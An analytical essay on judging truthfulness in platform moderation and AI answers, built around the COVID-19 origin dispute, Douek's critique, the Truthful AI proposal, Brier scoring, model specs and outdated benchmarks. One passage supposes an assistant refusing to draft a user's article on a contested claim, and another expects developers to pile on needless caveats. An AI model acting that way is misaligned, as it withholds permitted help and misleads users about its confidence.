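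Funke (2021), in *6 things we've learned from one year of coronavirus misinformation*, reported that PolitiFact had checked nearly 800 claims in about a year and rated 60% of them, roughly 480, False or worse. Its withdrawn rating of the man-made claim was one of these. According to First Draft's *The first six months of the pandemic*, the largest category of debunked claims was about the spread of the virus in communities, and included false accusations that particular groups were spreading it. Science Feedback argues that popular lists of things the authorities got wrong mostly repeat unsupported claims, such as that ivermectin works against COVID-19. As a fact-checker it has an interest in that conclusion, but many large clinical trials support its position on ivermectin.

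Selection can also hide errors, because a mistaken verdict that nobody rechecks looks just like a correct one. So the available evidence suggests that most enforced health verdicts hold up, but we can't tell from it whether the failure rate is nearer 2% or 10%.

### Douek's narrower role for platforms

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, accepts that online health misinformation kills people, but she thinks platforms deferred to expert bodies too widely and that "medical misinformation" is not a coherent category. Platforms first said they treated false claims about COVID-19 differently from other falsehoods because the claims could lead directly to physical harm and bodies like the WHO could verify them. Under political pressure, companies then began removing claims that fit those reasons badly, including that 5G networks spread the virus and that it was man-made.

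Believing such claims can lead people to do harm, but Douek thinks this justifies removing a claim only when the claim is the reason the person doesn't know about the harm. Someone who swallows a supposed cure doesn't know that it will hurt him because he was misled, whereas someone who sets fire to a phone mast knows that he is damaging property. The distinction is useful, but it considers only the person who believes the claim, and not others who didn't choose the risk either, such as a neighbour who can't call an ambulance because the mast has burned down.

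Douek draws support from American free-speech law, which doesn't bind platforms but has dealt with the same problem for longer. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that falsity alone doesn't remove constitutional protection. Yet a doctor who gives a patient bad advice can be sued for malpractice, though the doctor may give the same advice to millions of television viewers. The law treats the two cases differently because the patient relies on the doctor personally and the medical profession sets the standard. Following the legal scholar Claudia Haupt, Douek calls such a profession a "knowledge community", with shared methods for deciding what counts as good advice.

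Platforms are not knowledge communities, and they adopted the WHO's conclusions without its methods. They therefore had no way to justify departing from official guidance when it lagged behind medical opinion, or to choose between authorities that disagreed.

Douek would have platforms remove posts directly linked to serious physical harm, such as advice to take a dangerous or useless cure for a deadly disease. But she would probably protect a post that argues about whether a government should approve a drug that readers can't yet get. She would also leave up claims about the virus's origin. She would set stricter rules for advertisements, because people rely on sellers to be honest about what they sell. She also wants companies to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who talk to governments, and to open their data to researchers. Meta rejected its own Oversight Board's recommendation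 to review its pandemic measures and publish the findings.

She thinks heavy-handed removal makes people suspicious of official information even when every deleted claim is false. The error-cost rule leaves out this damage. If we call it D, a platform should remove a claim only when p > (C + D) / (C + H). If C equals H and the platform is 80% sure the claim is false, removal stops being worthwhile once D exceeds 0.6 of H. Nobody has measured D, but it is unlikely to be zero, and it is probably larger where people already distrust the platform.

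### Shared sources, interests and delay

Agreement among many organisations is a weaker reason to defer to them if they all rely on one source. Boeke and Mittemeijer-Ooteman write that WHO statements became the key reference for governments, fact-checkers and the media. Suppose the WHO, a fact-checker and a newspaper each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a claim. If they investigate independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If the other two only repeat the WHO, it is still one in ten. A platform that considers suppressing a true claim ten times as bad as leaving a false one up needs to be about 91% sure that a claim is false before suppressing it, so it should suppress the claim in the first case but not in the second.

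A defender can reply that the platform should count the WHO once, even when several fact-checkers rely on it, and that one good source is still better than a moderator's guess. Shared sources also let a correction spread as quickly as the error did. These points are fair, but counting the WHO once requires someone to trace where each verdict came from. Facebook's staff cited fact-checkers and its public notice cited health organisations, but those may not have been separate grounds for the ban.

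Some of the experts had a stake in the answer, including Daszak, whose organisation had worked with the Wuhan institute. The Lancet took more than a year to publish a note on the undisclosed conflicts of interest behind its letter. More troubling for deference, Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side of the WHO's mission to Wuhan, later described negotiations with China over the mission's report. According to Boeke and Mittemeijer-Ooteman, the report could mention a laboratory leak only if it called one very unlikely and recommended no further research.

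A letter from 27 scientists is not an institution's finding, and no one following a careful rule would have treated it as one. That defense doesn't apply to the mission's report, which had the WHO's name on it. A better defense is that the WHO had some capacity to correct itself, since by mid-April 2021 its director-general had said publicly that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. Requiring experts to disclose their interests would also help, but bat coronavirus research is such a small field that excluding everyone with a connection to the work would exclude much of the expertise.

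Platforms and journalists also treated "no evidence for" as "false". The Oversight Board saw an exchange in which Meta asked a health authority whether the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks was false. The authority answered that there was "no evidence" that they did, but noted reported cases of heart inflammation after vaccination. Meta relied on answers like this to decide which claims to remove.

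How much "no evidence" means depends on how hard anyone has looked. When Science Feedback says that no evidence suggests vaccines raise the risk of death, it can cite studies that looked at deaths and found fewer among vaccinated people. In early 2020 no outside investigator had examined the Wuhan laboratories' records, so the lack of evidence for an accident there meant very little. In June 2021 Axios described platforms as struggling to ban false information without overreacting to information that was "merely unverified". Reporting "no evidence" as "false" misstates an expert body's verdict, and a platform can largely avoid this mistake by repeating the body's actual words.

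The remaining complaint is that revision came late. Facebook lifted its ban about six weeks after the director-general's statement, although that statement concerned a laboratory leak in general and did not endorse the man-made claim. The Oversight Board later recommended a fixed schedule of reviews, for example every three or six months, with a public log of changes and a way for outsiders to challenge a verdict. A three-month review of the February rule would have fallen on 8 May, 18 days before Facebook reversed it, and a six-month review would have fallen in August, so a schedule would have made little difference to this claim. It would matter more for claims that are never taken up by a president or in a letter to Science.

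### What deference would ask of an AI system

An AI system that deferred to an expert body would repeat the body's rating, name the body and give the date. For example, a chatbot could say that in June 2025 the WHO's advisory group considered an animal source best supported but the origin unresolved. It would fail the standard if it said flatly that the virus came from an animal, or that the WHO had debunked a laboratory leak.

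Fact-checkers already have similar advice. Meedan's *COVID-19 / Five tips for fact-checking during a pandemic* recommends stating the date and time the checker consulted the health information. The Oversight Board likewise wanted Meta to explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence available when Meta last reviewed the policy.

A standard that names an expert body is also easier to enforce than one that appeals to consensus. In 2022 California made it unprofessional conduct for doctors to give patients COVID-19 advice that contradicted "contemporary scientific consensus". One federal court upheld the law. Four weeks later another found it unconstitutionally vague because the consensus on a new disease is hard to determine, and the state repealed it in 2023. If the standard is what the WHO's advisers wrote in June 2025, an evaluator can look it up.

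The weakness of such a standard is that a system can meet it by accurately repeating an expert body's mistake. In April 2021, a chatbot that correctly quoted the WHO-China team's phrase "extremely unlikely" would have met the standard, and many users would have come away too confident. The body's name and the rating's date let users discount the rating if they know something about the body, but most people won't know enough to do that.

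Keeping up with revisions is also hard for AI systems. Vladika and colleagues asked eight language models, all released by January 2025, about the 512 medical questions whose verdicts had changed. Without looking up sources, the models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time.

Giving a model the new text helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them the old medical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Its answers were clinically correct in 91.6% of cases, so many of the incomplete ones were still medically acceptable.

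Qwen3-4B, a small model studied in more detail, kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the guideline had changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% where the guideline had added something new. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced how often it kept outdated content overall, from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase how often it fully incorporated the revision. Official views of the virus's origin have also changed mostly in strength or certainty, with the same hypotheses rated more or less likely than before. An evaluator who enforces deference would therefore have to check that a system reports the current strength of a rating, as well as the right body and date.

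## The case for judging confidence and revising verdicts

A chatbot that quotes the WHO accurately also passes on the WHO's mistakes. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators judge the answer itself by how likely it is to be false and how sure it sounds. They would let an AI system take almost any position on an open question, including an unpopular one, as long as it doesn't express more certainty than the evidence supports. A chatbot that told millions of people that the virus certainly came from a laboratory, or that it certainly didn't, would fail.

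They expect evaluators to make mistakes too, so they want many rulings to be provisional and open to constant re-examination.

### From an answer to a ruling

Suppose a user asks a chatbot at the end of March 2021 where COVID-19 came from. The chatbot replies that the virus didn't come from a laboratory, that a joint team of WHO and Chinese experts called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, and that the virus passed from an animal to a person at the Huanan market.

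The evaluator first splits the answer into claims and judges each one separately, in the context of the claims before it, because a single verdict on the whole answer would hide the differences between them. The chatbot reported the joint team's phrase correctly. But it stated as fact that the virus had not come from a laboratory, when nobody knew whether it had. Its claim about the market also went beyond the evidence of the time, since the studies that mapped the early cases did not appear until 2022.

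Some claims also have more than one meaning. Evans and colleagues give the example of calling Everest the biggest mountain in the world, which is true of its height but not of its volume. They suggest giving each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1, then weighting the scores by how likely listeners are to understand the claim that way. "COVID-19 came from a lab" needs this treatment. If 60% of listeners take it to mean an engineered virus, which the evaluator scores at 0.08, and 40% take it to mean any research accident, which scores 0.25, the claim as a whole scores

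0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.148.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a careful speaker does better. Someone who says that a researcher may have caught a natural virus is scored on that claim alone. Facebook's rule didn't separate claims this way, and its own staff called a ban on the claim that the virus was man-made a ban on the "Wuhan lab leak theory".

The evaluator then estimates how likely each claim is to be false, using everything known by the time of the ruling. A claim that is probably true can still fail if the system states it with far too much confidence. The experts surveyed in 2024 gave natural spillover an average probability of 77%. An evaluator who agreed with them would still object to a chatbot that stated an animal origin as fact, because claims with that probability turn out false almost a quarter of the time.

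A claim that is likely to be false is negligent only if an AI system could have recognised this when it made the claim. Evans and colleagues don't want this test to depend on the particular system's abilities, because companies could then escape blame by deploying systems that seem weak. One option is to put other AI systems in the same situation and see whether almost all of them give a more truthful answer, counting "I don't know" as truthful. Another is to train a group of benchmark systems to predict the evaluators' accuracy scores. A statement is then negligent only if both the evaluators and the benchmark systems score it below a set threshold.

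A chatbot might have said in early 2020 that no serious scientist thought a laboratory accident was plausible. An evaluator who has since read the scientists' private messages might score that claim at 0.05. A benchmark system restricted to what the public could read at the time might score it at 0.5. If the threshold is 0.3, the claim is false but not negligent.

That result is fair to the developer, who couldn't have read those messages either. But the test is weak during a premature consensus, because benchmark systems learn from the same public record as the system they help to judge. They will probably share its mistake, and then no one will be faulted. Evans and colleagues recognise that all the systems in a field might make the same false statement, and suggest that evaluators could build their own for comparison. That would help only if the new system were more sceptical of the public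 record than the others.

They also want penalties to rise steeply with the severity of a falsehood. One formula they offer is (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, where a higher a puts more weight on the worst statements. With a = 1, a clear falsehood with an accuracy of 0.05 counts about as much as two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5. With a = 4, it counts about as much as 13 of them. A developer who wanted a good average would worry much more about a clear falsehood than about a slightly careless phrase.

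Applying the full procedure to every sentence a chatbot produces would be too expensive. Evans and colleagues propose tiers, with cheap public software at the bottom and exhaustive investigations at the top, perhaps by a panel of specialists or by randomly chosen citizens with time to study the subject. The lower tiers would predict the top tier's decisions. Facebook also used software to apply its verdicts, but that software predicted whether a post matched an item on a list, and the list was not based on any investigation.

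The evaluators also have to understand a subject at least as well as the systems they judge. Otherwise they must either penalise claims they can't verify, and lose the benefit of the system's superior knowledge, or accept those claims and allow the system to lie. In 2021 Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions, which is no longer a safe assumption. This matters less for the virus's origin, because the main obstacle for investigators is missing records and samples.

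### Allowing doubt and dissent

For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest treating overconfident statements as negligent and allowing sufficiently unconfident ones. In their example, a system would fail if it flatly said that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment. It could pass by saying that such laws don't seem to reduce employment substantially in most places, but that many people interpret the evidence differently. This answer leans the same way as the flat claim, but it gives the user a reason to look further.

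A claim that includes a probability can still be confident. Someone who has considered all the evidence and announces that God is exactly 72% likely to exist expresses uncertainty about God but great confidence in the number. An evaluator could find that statement negligent whether the figure was too high or too low. Similarly, the CIA thinks a research-related origin is more likely, but with low confidence, and a chatbot that left out the low confidence would mislead people.

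The proposal allows dissent even on questions that seem settled. A system could say that the Earth looks flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. It could also say that the adjudicators would probably rate its next statement false, and that it was making the statement so that they could reassess it. Evans and colleagues accept this because evaluators can be wrong about such questions, and people discover a mistaken consensus by exploring other views. They would regard a rule that banned an opinion regardless of its caveats as a warning sign. A chatbot version of Facebook's ban would be such a rule if it made no exception for speculation.

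A system might then get away with any claim by starting it with "I think". Evans and colleagues would prevent this by treating "I think the sun is bright today" as a claim about the sun, unless the system has clearly said that it is only describing its own state. They also suggest that the standard might require a system to state the consensus view whenever it disagrees with that view. In March 2021, a chatbot arguing for a laboratory accident would have had to say that most virologists favoured an animal source. Users would have benefited from knowing that, even though the consensus was premature.

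Cherry-picking is harder to prevent. A chatbot could mention only the map of early cases, or only the missing animal host, without making a false statement. *Truthful AI* proposes that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change their minds. A system that had left out half the evidence would have to admit that it might, or risk stating a negligent falsehood. This safeguard works well for suspicious users but does little for those who see no reason to ask.

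### Scoring three answers

The Brier score is one way to turn this approach into numbers, though *Truthful AI* doesn't prescribe a formula. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better.

Nobody knows the outcome for the origin of COVID-19, so an evaluator can only calculate an expected score from its own credence, meaning the probability it gives the claim. If an assistant gives the lab leak a probability of p and the evaluator's credence is q, the expected score is

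q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same for every assistant because it depends only on how unsure the evaluator is. The assistants therefore differ only in the first term, which is the squared distance between the assistant's probability and the evaluator's.

Here are illustrative scores for three imaginary assistants answering in March 2021:

| Assistant's probability for a lab leak | Score if q = 0.02 | Score if q = 0.25 | Score if q = 0.60 |
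|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (dismissive) | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 (hedged) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 (nearly certain) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The hedged assistant never scores worst, because its probability lies between the other two. It scores best when q is between 0.11 and 0.575. Above 0.575, the nearly certain assistant scores best, so the ranking still depends on who is judging.

The column for q = 0.02 represents an evaluator who accepts a premature consensus. Someone who took the most prominent scientific statements of 2020 at face value might have had a credence about that low. The dismissive assistant would then get the best score, but the hedged one would do only 0.03 worse. Facebook's verdict led to deleted posts and restricted accounts, whereas the same mistake here would barely change a cautious answer's score. The nearly certain assistant's score, however, depends almost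 entirely on the evaluator's opinion.

An evaluator could reduce that dependence by penalising only answers that are far from every credence an informed person might reasonably hold. If reasonable credences run from 0.10 to 0.60, and the evaluator tolerates a gap of 0.30 beyond either end, the dismissive assistant passes because it is only 0.08 below the range, and the nearly certain one fails because it is 0.35 above. This fits the stated aim of *Truthful AI*, to prevent egregious untruths without forcing systems to agree. But if the evaluator extends the range to 0.70, the nearly certain assistant passes too. Someone still has to choose the range, though this is easier than choosing a single number, and people who disagree about the origin may be able to agree on a range.

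### What happens when a verdict changes

Evans and colleagues want evaluators to keep re-examining provisional verdicts even if no AI system repeats the claim. A penalty can stop systems from making a claim, so evaluators who wait to hear it again may never revisit their ruling. The developer should be able to submit evidence in its system's defence, and in at least some cases the evaluators should explain in detail how they reached their decision. A sharp move in a prediction market could also prompt a review.

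A review is useful only if the evaluator returns to the evidence. Evans and colleagues describe how an error could otherwise persist. Political actors might appoint sympathetic judges, who make a flawed ruling that later judges might cite. The error could also survive without anyone citing it if the institution relies on AI systems that it had earlier certified as truthful. (Rulings built into the AI graders used in training could spread in a similar way.) Evans and colleagues therefore want verdicts to rest ultimately on external evidence, with little weight on precedent.

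Much of the early treatment of the lab leak theory rested on something like precedent, with journalists and fact-checkers citing the same few expert statements. A reviewer who went back to the evidence in January 2021 would have noticed that no outside investigator had examined the Wuhan laboratories' records.

Developers need some idea of what an evaluator will accept, and giving up precedent makes that harder to predict. A company that trains a system to satisfy this year's rulings might find that they no longer apply next year. The negligence test partly solves this problem, because a new verdict would affect future answers without turning careful earlier ones into offences.

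In a footnote, Evans and colleagues suggest that if a penalised claim later turns out to be true, evaluators could remove or reverse the penalty where feasible. This is hard to combine with the negligence test. Suppose laboratory records surface in 2027 and prove there was an accident. The assistant that said 0.95 in March 2021 was right, but it was far too sure given the evidence it had. A developer whose system made twenty such claims, five of them true, would have five penalties reversed for lucky guesses.

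An evaluator can change its verdict on a claim without reversing the penalty for making it. When the evidence changes, the evaluator should immediately stop treating the claim as false. This serves the purpose Evans and colleagues give for provisional verdicts, which is to keep a bad precedent from permanently deterring AI systems from repeating a claim that may be true. Reversing the penalty makes more sense when the evaluator misread the evidence available at the time. If it had penalised the hedged assistant for saying 0.20 because it mistook the letter in The Lancet for the view of a whole field, it should reverse that penalty whether or not anyone ever proves a laboratory accident.

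### Working parts from medicine and science

Medicine already uses a form of provisional verdict. Panels that write "living" clinical guidelines revise a recommendation when important evidence arrives, without waiting years for a new edition. In November 2020, for example, the WHO advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients in its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs. In April 2022, after new trial results, it recommended the drug for people with milder illness who were at the highest risk of needing hospital care. The WHO labelled both recommendations conditional, so doctors who read the first one carefully knew it might change.

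Evaluators of AI systems could likewise publish each verdict with its strength, the evidence behind it and the date of its next review. They could also list events that would require an earlier review. For the virus's origin, these might include the discovery of an infected animal, the release of laboratory records, the retraction of a study used to reach the verdict, or a change of position by an official body cited in it.

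Such a list might have helped in 2021, when a fixed schedule of reviews would have made little difference to Facebook's rule. On 30 March the WHO's director-general said that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. If that statement had triggered a review, Facebook would have had to reconsider its rule about eight weeks before the reversal. Facebook might still have kept the ban, since the director-general didn't endorse the claim that the virus was man-made. But the review could at least have led Facebook to tell moderators and users that the ban did not cover accidents with a natural virus.

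Scientific journals have more experience telling readers that a verdict has changed. When a journal retracts a paper, it is supposed to explain in a published notice who is withdrawing the paper and why, link the notice to the original, and leave the original available but clearly marked. A journal can also publish an "expression of concern" while it investigates. PolitiFact did something similar when it withdrew its rating of the man-made claim before it had a new one.

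This system can work quickly. On 22 May 2020 The Lancet published a study reporting more deaths among COVID-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine, and within days the WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its drug trial. Outside researchers questioned the data, the journal published an expression of concern, and three of the paper's four authors retracted it on 4 June. By then the WHO had decided to resume that part of the trial.

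Retraction notices often fail to reach the people who relied on a paper, and researchers go on citing retracted work for years. An AI evaluator would have the same problem. It would need to tell the developer it had penalised and any others that had trained their systems to avoid the claim. Users who received the old answer also have an interest in the correction. Unlike a journal, a chatbot company may know who asked the question and could send them a corrected answer, but it would have to keep and search people's conversations, which many users would reasonably dislike. A public log of changed verdicts would reach fewer people but wouldn't require any surveillance.

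### Blanket caveats and false balance

Developers might respond to the standard by attaching a caveat to every sentence. Evans and colleagues compare this to long terms of service that almost nobody reads. They think the market would discourage it, because people see terms of service only once but would see the caveats constantly, and would prefer a system with fewer. Users also learn more from an occasional caveat than from a constant one.

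This is plausible but probably too optimistic. A company that faces a large penalty for a confident mistake and only mild irritation for a needless caveat will choose the caveat. That would be the right choice if negligence were the only test, because, as Evans and colleagues note, expressing less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood.

A Brier score penalises excessive doubt. If the evaluator gives the claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19 a probability of 0.001, an assistant that gives it 0.5 has an expected score of about 0.25, compared with 0.001 for one that agrees with the evaluator. Evans and colleagues also suggest checking a system's calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the claims it gives a 20% probability turn out to be true. Calibration can't replace the score, because if half the claims in a test are true, a system that gives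 every claim 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user tell which ones are true. An evaluator would therefore need to test for negligence in single answers and for accuracy across many.

False balance is a related danger, in which a system presents a weak position and a strong one as equals. Judging confidence properly works against this. A chatbot that says "some experts believe one thing and some another" suggests roughly even odds to many listeners, and on most scientific questions even odds are wrong. To pass, it should say which position has more support and roughly how much more. On the origin of COVID-19, it could say that specialists in the 2024 survey favoured an animal source, but that about a fifth thought an accident was more likely.

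Confidence is hard to judge when it is expressed in phrases like "likely" and "some experts", which don't correspond to exact probabilities and which people interpret differently. An evaluator could ask a sample of listeners what probability they took from an answer and score those probabilities. This would be in the spirit of the rule for ambiguous claims, which gives more weight to interpretations that listeners are more likely to adopt.

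### Manufactured doubt

An evaluator that is lenient about unsettled questions gives interested parties a reason to keep questions unsettled. Tobacco companies did this for decades, and one wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". A company or government that wanted AI systems to stop stating an inconvenient fact could pay for a few contrary studies and complain that the systems were overconfident.

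The tactic works if the evaluator treats any public disagreement as a sign that a question is unsettled. Evans and colleagues use a stricter test. They consider a question settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly find the answer uncontroversial. They point out that powerful interests dispute both the effects of the minimum wage and the theory of evolution, although the evidence is ambiguous only for the first. Under their test, a campaign would have to persuade people who study the evidence closely, which is harder than creating an impression of controversy.

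That test works less well when the interested parties also control the evidence or carry out the investigation. China has withheld records that could help test either origin hypothesis, and Daszak helped organise an influential letter while his organisation had a stake in the answer. The proposal handles manufactured certainty better. When the White House declared a laboratory leak the true origin in 2025, it cited no new finding that would justify such confidence, so an evaluator who looked for evidence would have had no reason to change q.

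Interested parties could also abuse the review process by demanding repeated reviews. A sensible rule would let anyone submit new evidence but wouldn't reopen a verdict merely because someone objected. Official statements are a harder case, because a government can produce one whenever it likes. They could trigger a short check for new evidence, and a full review would follow only if the check found some.

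### A truth that may never be known

Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, so their scores eventually reflect reality. We may never learn the origin of COVID-19. If we don't, the expected score measures only how far a system is from its evaluator, and nobody can use the question to check the evaluator's accuracy. This is the most serious objection, since a strongly biased evaluator could keep rewarding systems that share its bias.

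Related questions that do have answers offer a partial remedy. Evans and colleagues observe that many easily settled questions bear on difficult ones, such as what surveyed economists say about the minimum wage. In March 2021, evaluators and AI systems could have given probabilities that the WHO's director-general would call for more work on the laboratory hypothesis within a month, that anyone would find an infected market animal within a year, or that a second official inquiry would also call an accident extremely unlikely. All of these questions now have answers. An evaluator who gave the lab leak a probability of 0.02 would probably have done badly on the last question, and outsiders could have noticed.

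A good record on such questions is only indirect evidence of good judgement about the origin itself. Someone who understands politics but knows nothing about viruses could predict official statements very well. But the record would still show which evaluators were habitually overconfident, which is the fault they most need to avoid here.

A user deciding whether to support stricter laboratory safety rules can't wait for proof that may never come. For them, a well-founded probability of 20% is more useful than silence or false certainty.

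### What developers ask of their models now

At least one large developer has adopted rules that resemble parts of this proposal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. A model that followed these instructions in March 2021 could have put the chance of a laboratory accident at 20%, even though the WHO's joint team had called one extremely unlikely.

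In the same text, Anthropic also tells Claude not to convey less confidence than it has, and calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". It lists needless caveats among the responses that make Claude more annoying and less useful. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to represent several perspectives. One reason the company gives for restraint is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

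Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for instance in an application for practising debate, but they can't instruct Claude to give users false information that could deceive them.

Anthropic asks Claude to assert only what it believes, which is a standard of honesty and calibration in the terms of *Truthful AI*. Outsiders would find that hard to check. In the online version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic concedes that Claude might not always live up to the document and promises to be open about departures, for example in its models' system cards. That gives the public some information about failures but no way to challenge a particular answer.

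OpenAI published the current version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave, now organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

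Earlier versions had rules that bore more directly on contested questions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, under which models should assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and express uncertainty. The rule about uncertainty was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the October revision similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples may not help much with a question like the virus's origin, where the difficulty is deciding how much doubt to express.

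OpenAI has written that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, would mean adjudicating morality at a very broad level. It can't avoid factual questions in the same way, because its models answer them constantly, and each answer expresses some degree of confidence. The published rules also don't guarantee how the models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

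The transparency promises in these documents mostly concern rules and general behaviour. In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to further transparency when it significantly adapted its models' behaviour, such as to comply with local laws. This is useful, but it falls well short of a dated verdict on a claim, with reasons and a way to appeal.

No public body appears to provide that service today for AI statements on disputed factual questions. US federal rules for buying AI models don't create a tribunal to judge individual answers. Courts do sometimes rule on what a chatbot said. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's published policy. An adjudicator of claims about the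 virus's origin would have no such document, and would have to judge whether the chatbot had expressed the right amount of doubt.

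## Whether AI answers carry the same hazard as removed posts

Facebook silenced a person when it deleted a post that called the virus man-made, but an evaluator that faults a chatbot for the same claim does not. Evans and colleagues stress that their standards would apply only to AI systems, not to human speech. They also think people may accept harsh penalties for AI falsehoods because an AI system's right to lie matters less than a person's. A user who disagrees with a chatbot about the virus can say so anywhere without risking an account.

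This weakens Mill's argument as a case against AI standards. Mill thought people could rely on an opinion only if others were free to contradict it, and people would still have that freedom under a standard for AI. But people increasingly write with AI, so the standard could also affect their own speech. For example, an assistant might refuse to draft someone's article arguing for a laboratory accident because an evaluator has ruled against the claim.

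AI looks more dangerous than a platform in another respect. During Facebook's ban, readers could still find Wade's article or the letter in Science, but an assistant usually gives one answer, and it may give much the same one to millions of people. Someone whose post is deleted can also notice and appeal, whereas nobody appeals when a chatbot has learned not to give an answer, because nobody sees the missing answer. Evans and colleagues think that AI may eventually produce most of the world's meaningful communication and that the first standards could last for decades, so an entrenched mistake could spread very widely.

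The three views start to differ here. Critics who oppose enforcing any verdict on an open question can see the single answer as a reason to be stricter with AI than with platforms. Defenders of expert bodies can reply that AI answers are easier to correct, because one company can change every answer its model gives, whereas in 2021 newspapers, fact-checkers and platforms each had to correct themselves. Those who would judge an answer by its confidence care most about the wording. An assistant that still gives a laboratory accident a 15% chance when the evidence supports 25% does little harm, while one that still flatly denies it could mislead a lot of people. Much of this dispute depends on how long an old verdict stays in an AI system, which people could measure.

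### How an old verdict can persist

A language model's answers draw mostly on the text it was trained on, which goes out of date. Vladika and colleagues tested eight models and found that they often gave outdated verdicts on medical questions. To look for a cause, they searched the published training data of one model, OLMo 2, for the title of each medical review. Older reviews turned up more often than recent ones, probably because websites and later papers had had more time to repeat them. A new verdict therefore starts at a disadvantage even when it is in the training data.

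How much this matters varies between models. On a standard accuracy score, Llama 3.3 matched the new verdicts better than the old ones by 7.4 points, whereas Qwen 2.5 matched the old ones better by 4.8. Only further training changes what a model has absorbed, so a correction usually has to wait months for the next version. A downloaded model keeps its old verdict until its owner replaces it. For the origin of COVID-19, either the old or the new verdict could be more common in the training text, because news sites repeated the dismissals of 2020 very widely, but the reversal of 2021 also received a huge amount of coverage.

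Tests can also preserve an old verdict. Developers measure a model's accuracy with standard sets of questions, each with a stored answer. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected the questions whose answers change over time from five widely used tests and looked up the current answers on the web. One test still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. They then asked eight models the same questions and counted how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer.

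| Test | Released | Time-sensitive answers out of date by July 2025 | Current answers marked wrong, worst-affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

All the percentages are shares of the time-sensitive questions, not of the whole test. Those in the last column are probably too high. GPT-4o-mini was the worst-affected model on four of the five tests, but Jiang and colleagues had also used it to extract the current answers from web pages, which may partly explain why its own answers matched them. On Natural Questions, its figure implies that it gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key, which would be remarkable for a small model. The figures for the other seven models still ranged from about 8% to 22%.

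A developer who trains a model to do well on a test with an outdated answer key rewards it for the old answer. Correcting the key takes minutes once somebody notices the mistake, but people may keep using the uncorrected version for years. Scholars cited TruthfulQA more than 1,000 times in 2024.

Companies also train models with graders, which are AI systems that learn from rated examples how to score answers. A grader trained on the fact-checks published in 2020 would have learned PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire" rating of Li-Meng Yan's claim that the virus was man-made, and it might have applied that rating too broadly. An article from Poynter (2021), which owns PolitiFact, described the same rating as a dismissal of the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory. If journalists can confuse the two claims, a grader probably can too.

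The published ratings also changed. In February 2021, when Facebook adopted its ban, USA Today changed the rating on a March 2020 fact-check to "Partly False". The new headline, which Fox News quotes, said that the virus was not man-made but that its origin remained unclear. To apply such a change, an AI company would have to relabel the grader's examples, retrain the grader, and then retrain the models it had scored. This is probably the slowest kind of correction, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has made it.

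The remaining danger is an assistant that searches only approved sites. The White House launched one on 29 September 2026. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, notes that it promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. An assistant limited to such sources could use the White House page that declares a laboratory leak the true origin of the virus, but not SAGO's report.

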